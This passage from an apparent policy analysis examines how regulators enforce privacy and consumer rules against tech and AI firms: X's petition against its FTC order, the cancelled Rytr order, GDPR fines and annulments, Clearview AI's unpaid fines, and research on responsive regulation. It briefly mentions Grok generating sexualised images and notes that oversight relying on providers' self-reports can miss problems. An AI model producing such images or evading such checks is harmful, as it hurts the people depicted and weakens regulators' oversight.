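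X also says that FTI Consulting, which became assessor after the accounting firm EY resigned in early 2023, found no material breach in the two years to May 2025. X says it has answered more than 200 demand letters from the FTC and spent close to $17 million on compliance. It adds that a California appeals court found that Twitter's privacy policy did disclose the advertising use, although the state's supreme court is reviewing whether the claimants had standing to sue. Finally, it argues that the order takes engineers away from AI work at its sister company xAI.

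In a letter of reply (Senator Markey's office, 2026), three senators noted that the order names Twitter's successors and that the cost is about $4.25 million a year for a company Musk had valued at $44 billion. They also thought Grok's sexualised images called for more scrutiny of X's data practices. FTI's clean assessment ended seven months before those images spread, so it cannot settle that point.

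Twelve states support the petition and privacy groups oppose it, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026). The FTC (2026) took public comments until 2 July and said it would then vote. It does not appear to have announced a decision by early December.

The FTC has already cancelled one negotiated order with an AI provider. Rytr sells a writing assistant that could generate customer reviews. The FTC alleged that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, which were likely to be used to deceive, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order*. In December 2024, Rytr accepted an order banning it from offering any review-generating service. The FTC cancelled that order on 22 December 2025.

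The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* released Rytr on the grounds that the original complaint described no violation and that the ban burdened AI innovation, not because the company had reformed. The first reason is a serious one, because the complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false review written with Rytr, and people can use a drafting tool for honest reviews too. But two of the commissioners had already made that argument in 2024, when they were outvoted. By the time of the release, one of them had become chairman.

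The White House had also asked for the change when, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told the FTC to review all its orders and seek to modify or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. Setting aside the Rytr order was the first result, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. The change of majority has also benefited companies outside AI, since the FTC has cancelled merger settlements with Exxon and Chevron. It had finalized the Exxon order by a vote of 3–2 on 16 January 2025, according to the FTC's *Order Denying Petition to Reopen*, four days before the new president took office.

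Orders approved by close votes seem more fragile. If the close vote is the main cause, X's order should be safer, because commissioners of both parties approved it. But Law360's *The End Of An 'Independent' FTC* reports that a Supreme Court ruling has since ended the commissioners' independence from the president, so even a unanimous order may now depend on who wins the next election. In the repeated game described earlier, that dependence leads a provider to give less weight to the future.

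### European fines and how many survive

European authorities have announced €7.1 billion in GDPR fines since May 2018, but courts have annulled or companies are still contesting about €2.8 billion (nearly 40%) of that, according to Alliance Risk figures reported by PPC Land (2026). Two fines account for roughly 70% of the annulled or contested money, if the total includes both: Meta's €1.2 billion fine, which is under appeal in Ireland, and Amazon's €746 million fine, which a Luxembourg court annulled in March 2026. The share of individual fines annulled or contested could therefore be much lower than 40%.

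The Amazon case also shows that a company whose fine is annulled may still have broken the law. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. The regulator can reconsider the case.

Only 1.3% of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine, PPC Land reports. Noyb, a campaign group and fierce critic of the Irish regulator, calculates that Ireland has collected just 0.6% of the fines it imposed on major companies. Much of that money is tied up in appeals, so the low figure reflects delay as well as failure to collect.

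These totals are of little use for studying negotiated compliance because they combine all cases that did not end in a fine. A complaint that a company settled by fixing its product counts the same as one that an authority let drop. To compare negotiated compliance with penalties, researchers would need separate counts of corrective orders and amicable settlements, and evidence of whether the corrections lasted.

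Generative AI makes up a tiny part of the privacy enforcement record. PPC Land writes that eight years of GDPR enforcement against major AI providers produced exactly one final penalty, the OpenAI fine that the Rome court annulled. Italy's Garante also fined Luka €5 million over Replika in 2025, so the claim is true only if Luka is too small to count as a major provider. Cross-Border Data Forum limits the claim to the period when generative AI reached the public, but that period includes February 2023, the date the Garante gave for Luka's infringements. The claim holds for ChatGPT's launch but not for generative AI as a whole.

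With the Character.AI fine of July 2026, the Garante alone has imposed at least three fines on AI providers, totaling about €20 million. The court's decision removed three-quarters of that total. Luka's fine is under challenge but, as far as is known, still stands.

### Clearview AI, which would not bargain

Clearview AI is an example of a provider that sees no reason to negotiate. The New York company copied billions of photos from the web to build a face-recognition service for police forces. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million the next year because Clearview had ignored the French regulator's order, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview is not known to have paid any of these fines. It says that it has no offices or customers in the EU and that the GDPR does not apply to it.

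A European authority cannot easily seize money in New York or suspend a service with no customers in its country. One of the few measures left is to threaten individuals who may want to travel to Europe. The Dutch authority said it was looking into whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible.

Clearview did bargain at home. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit that the American Civil Liberties Union had brought under Illinois's biometric data law, and agreed to stop selling its face database to most private companies across the United States. The difference probably arose because an Illinois court could reach its assets and customers, and had little to do with the company's attitude to privacy. DeepSeek falls between the two situations, because it has no base in Europe but has users there.

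### Studies of other industries

Individual cases cannot show whether responsive regulation works better than the alternatives. Braithwaite lists several studies as evidence that it works. Together they give the theory some support, though less than his list suggests.

Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen and Christine Parker used a survey of 999 large Australian businesses to test the theory on the country's competition and consumer regulator. They separated two ideas that Ayres and Braithwaite had combined, tit-for-tat and the restorative approach of winning a firm's agreement. Their results, published in 2009, gave the theory only mixed support. Nielsen and Parker asked firms how officials had actually treated them, which is a great strength of the study. But the firms also reported on their own compliance, and a manager who resents an inspector may describe both the inspector and the firm's response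 differently from a manager who liked the inspector.

Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues pooled the results of earlier studies in *What works? A systematic review of corporate crime deterrence* (2016). They found that offending fell most consistently where authorities combined several kinds of measure, such as inspections, education and penalties, and that single measures did less well. This fits the enforcement pyramid, but it would equally fit a regulator that used every measure at once, so it does not show that starting gently and escalating step by step caused the reductions.

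Ka Wai Choi and colleagues (2016) studied responsive enforcement of disclosure rules for companies. Disclosure is convenient to study because researchers can compare what the rule requires with what the company published. For the same reason, success in enforcing disclosure rules is most relevant to notices and privacy policies, which AI regulators already obtain fairly easily.

### Applying the results to AI

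Gray's finding about assessments applies to AI almost unchanged. Meta and LinkedIn report to the Irish regulator on their own training safeguards, and OpenAI's safety committee depends on staff to tell it what happens in tests. An assessor who relies on such reports can miss the same problems PwC missed. The remedy in Facebook's second order also applies to AI and may work better there, because anyone with an account can ask a chatbot for something it is supposed to refuse, whereas no outsider could see Facebook passing data to an app developer.

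The studies of whole industries are harder to apply to AI providers. In a sample of hundreds of firms, one firm's peculiarities matter little, but only a handful of providers develop the most capable models, and they differ in ownership, products and attitude to regulators. If three of them improved after a threat, it would be hard to separate the threat's effect from that of a new chief executive or a lawsuit. Having so few companies makes close supervision affordable but also raises the risk of regulatory capture.

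Measurement is also a problem. An environmental agency can sample the water below a factory before and after an inspection, but a chatbot has no equally settled quantity to sample.

The speed of change also makes the American timetable look badly suited to AI. An assessor who visits every two years may find that the provider has replaced the model several times between visits. John Villafranco, a lawyer at Kelley Drye, argues in *Rethinking FTC Order Duration* (2026) that the FTC has not seriously reconsidered its 20-year default in decades. His firm's comment supports the case for shorter orders, but the interval between checks matters more than the length of the order. Five years of quarterly tests would produce twenty checks, compared with ten from twenty years of assessments every two years, and the people who made the promise might still be at the company for all of them.
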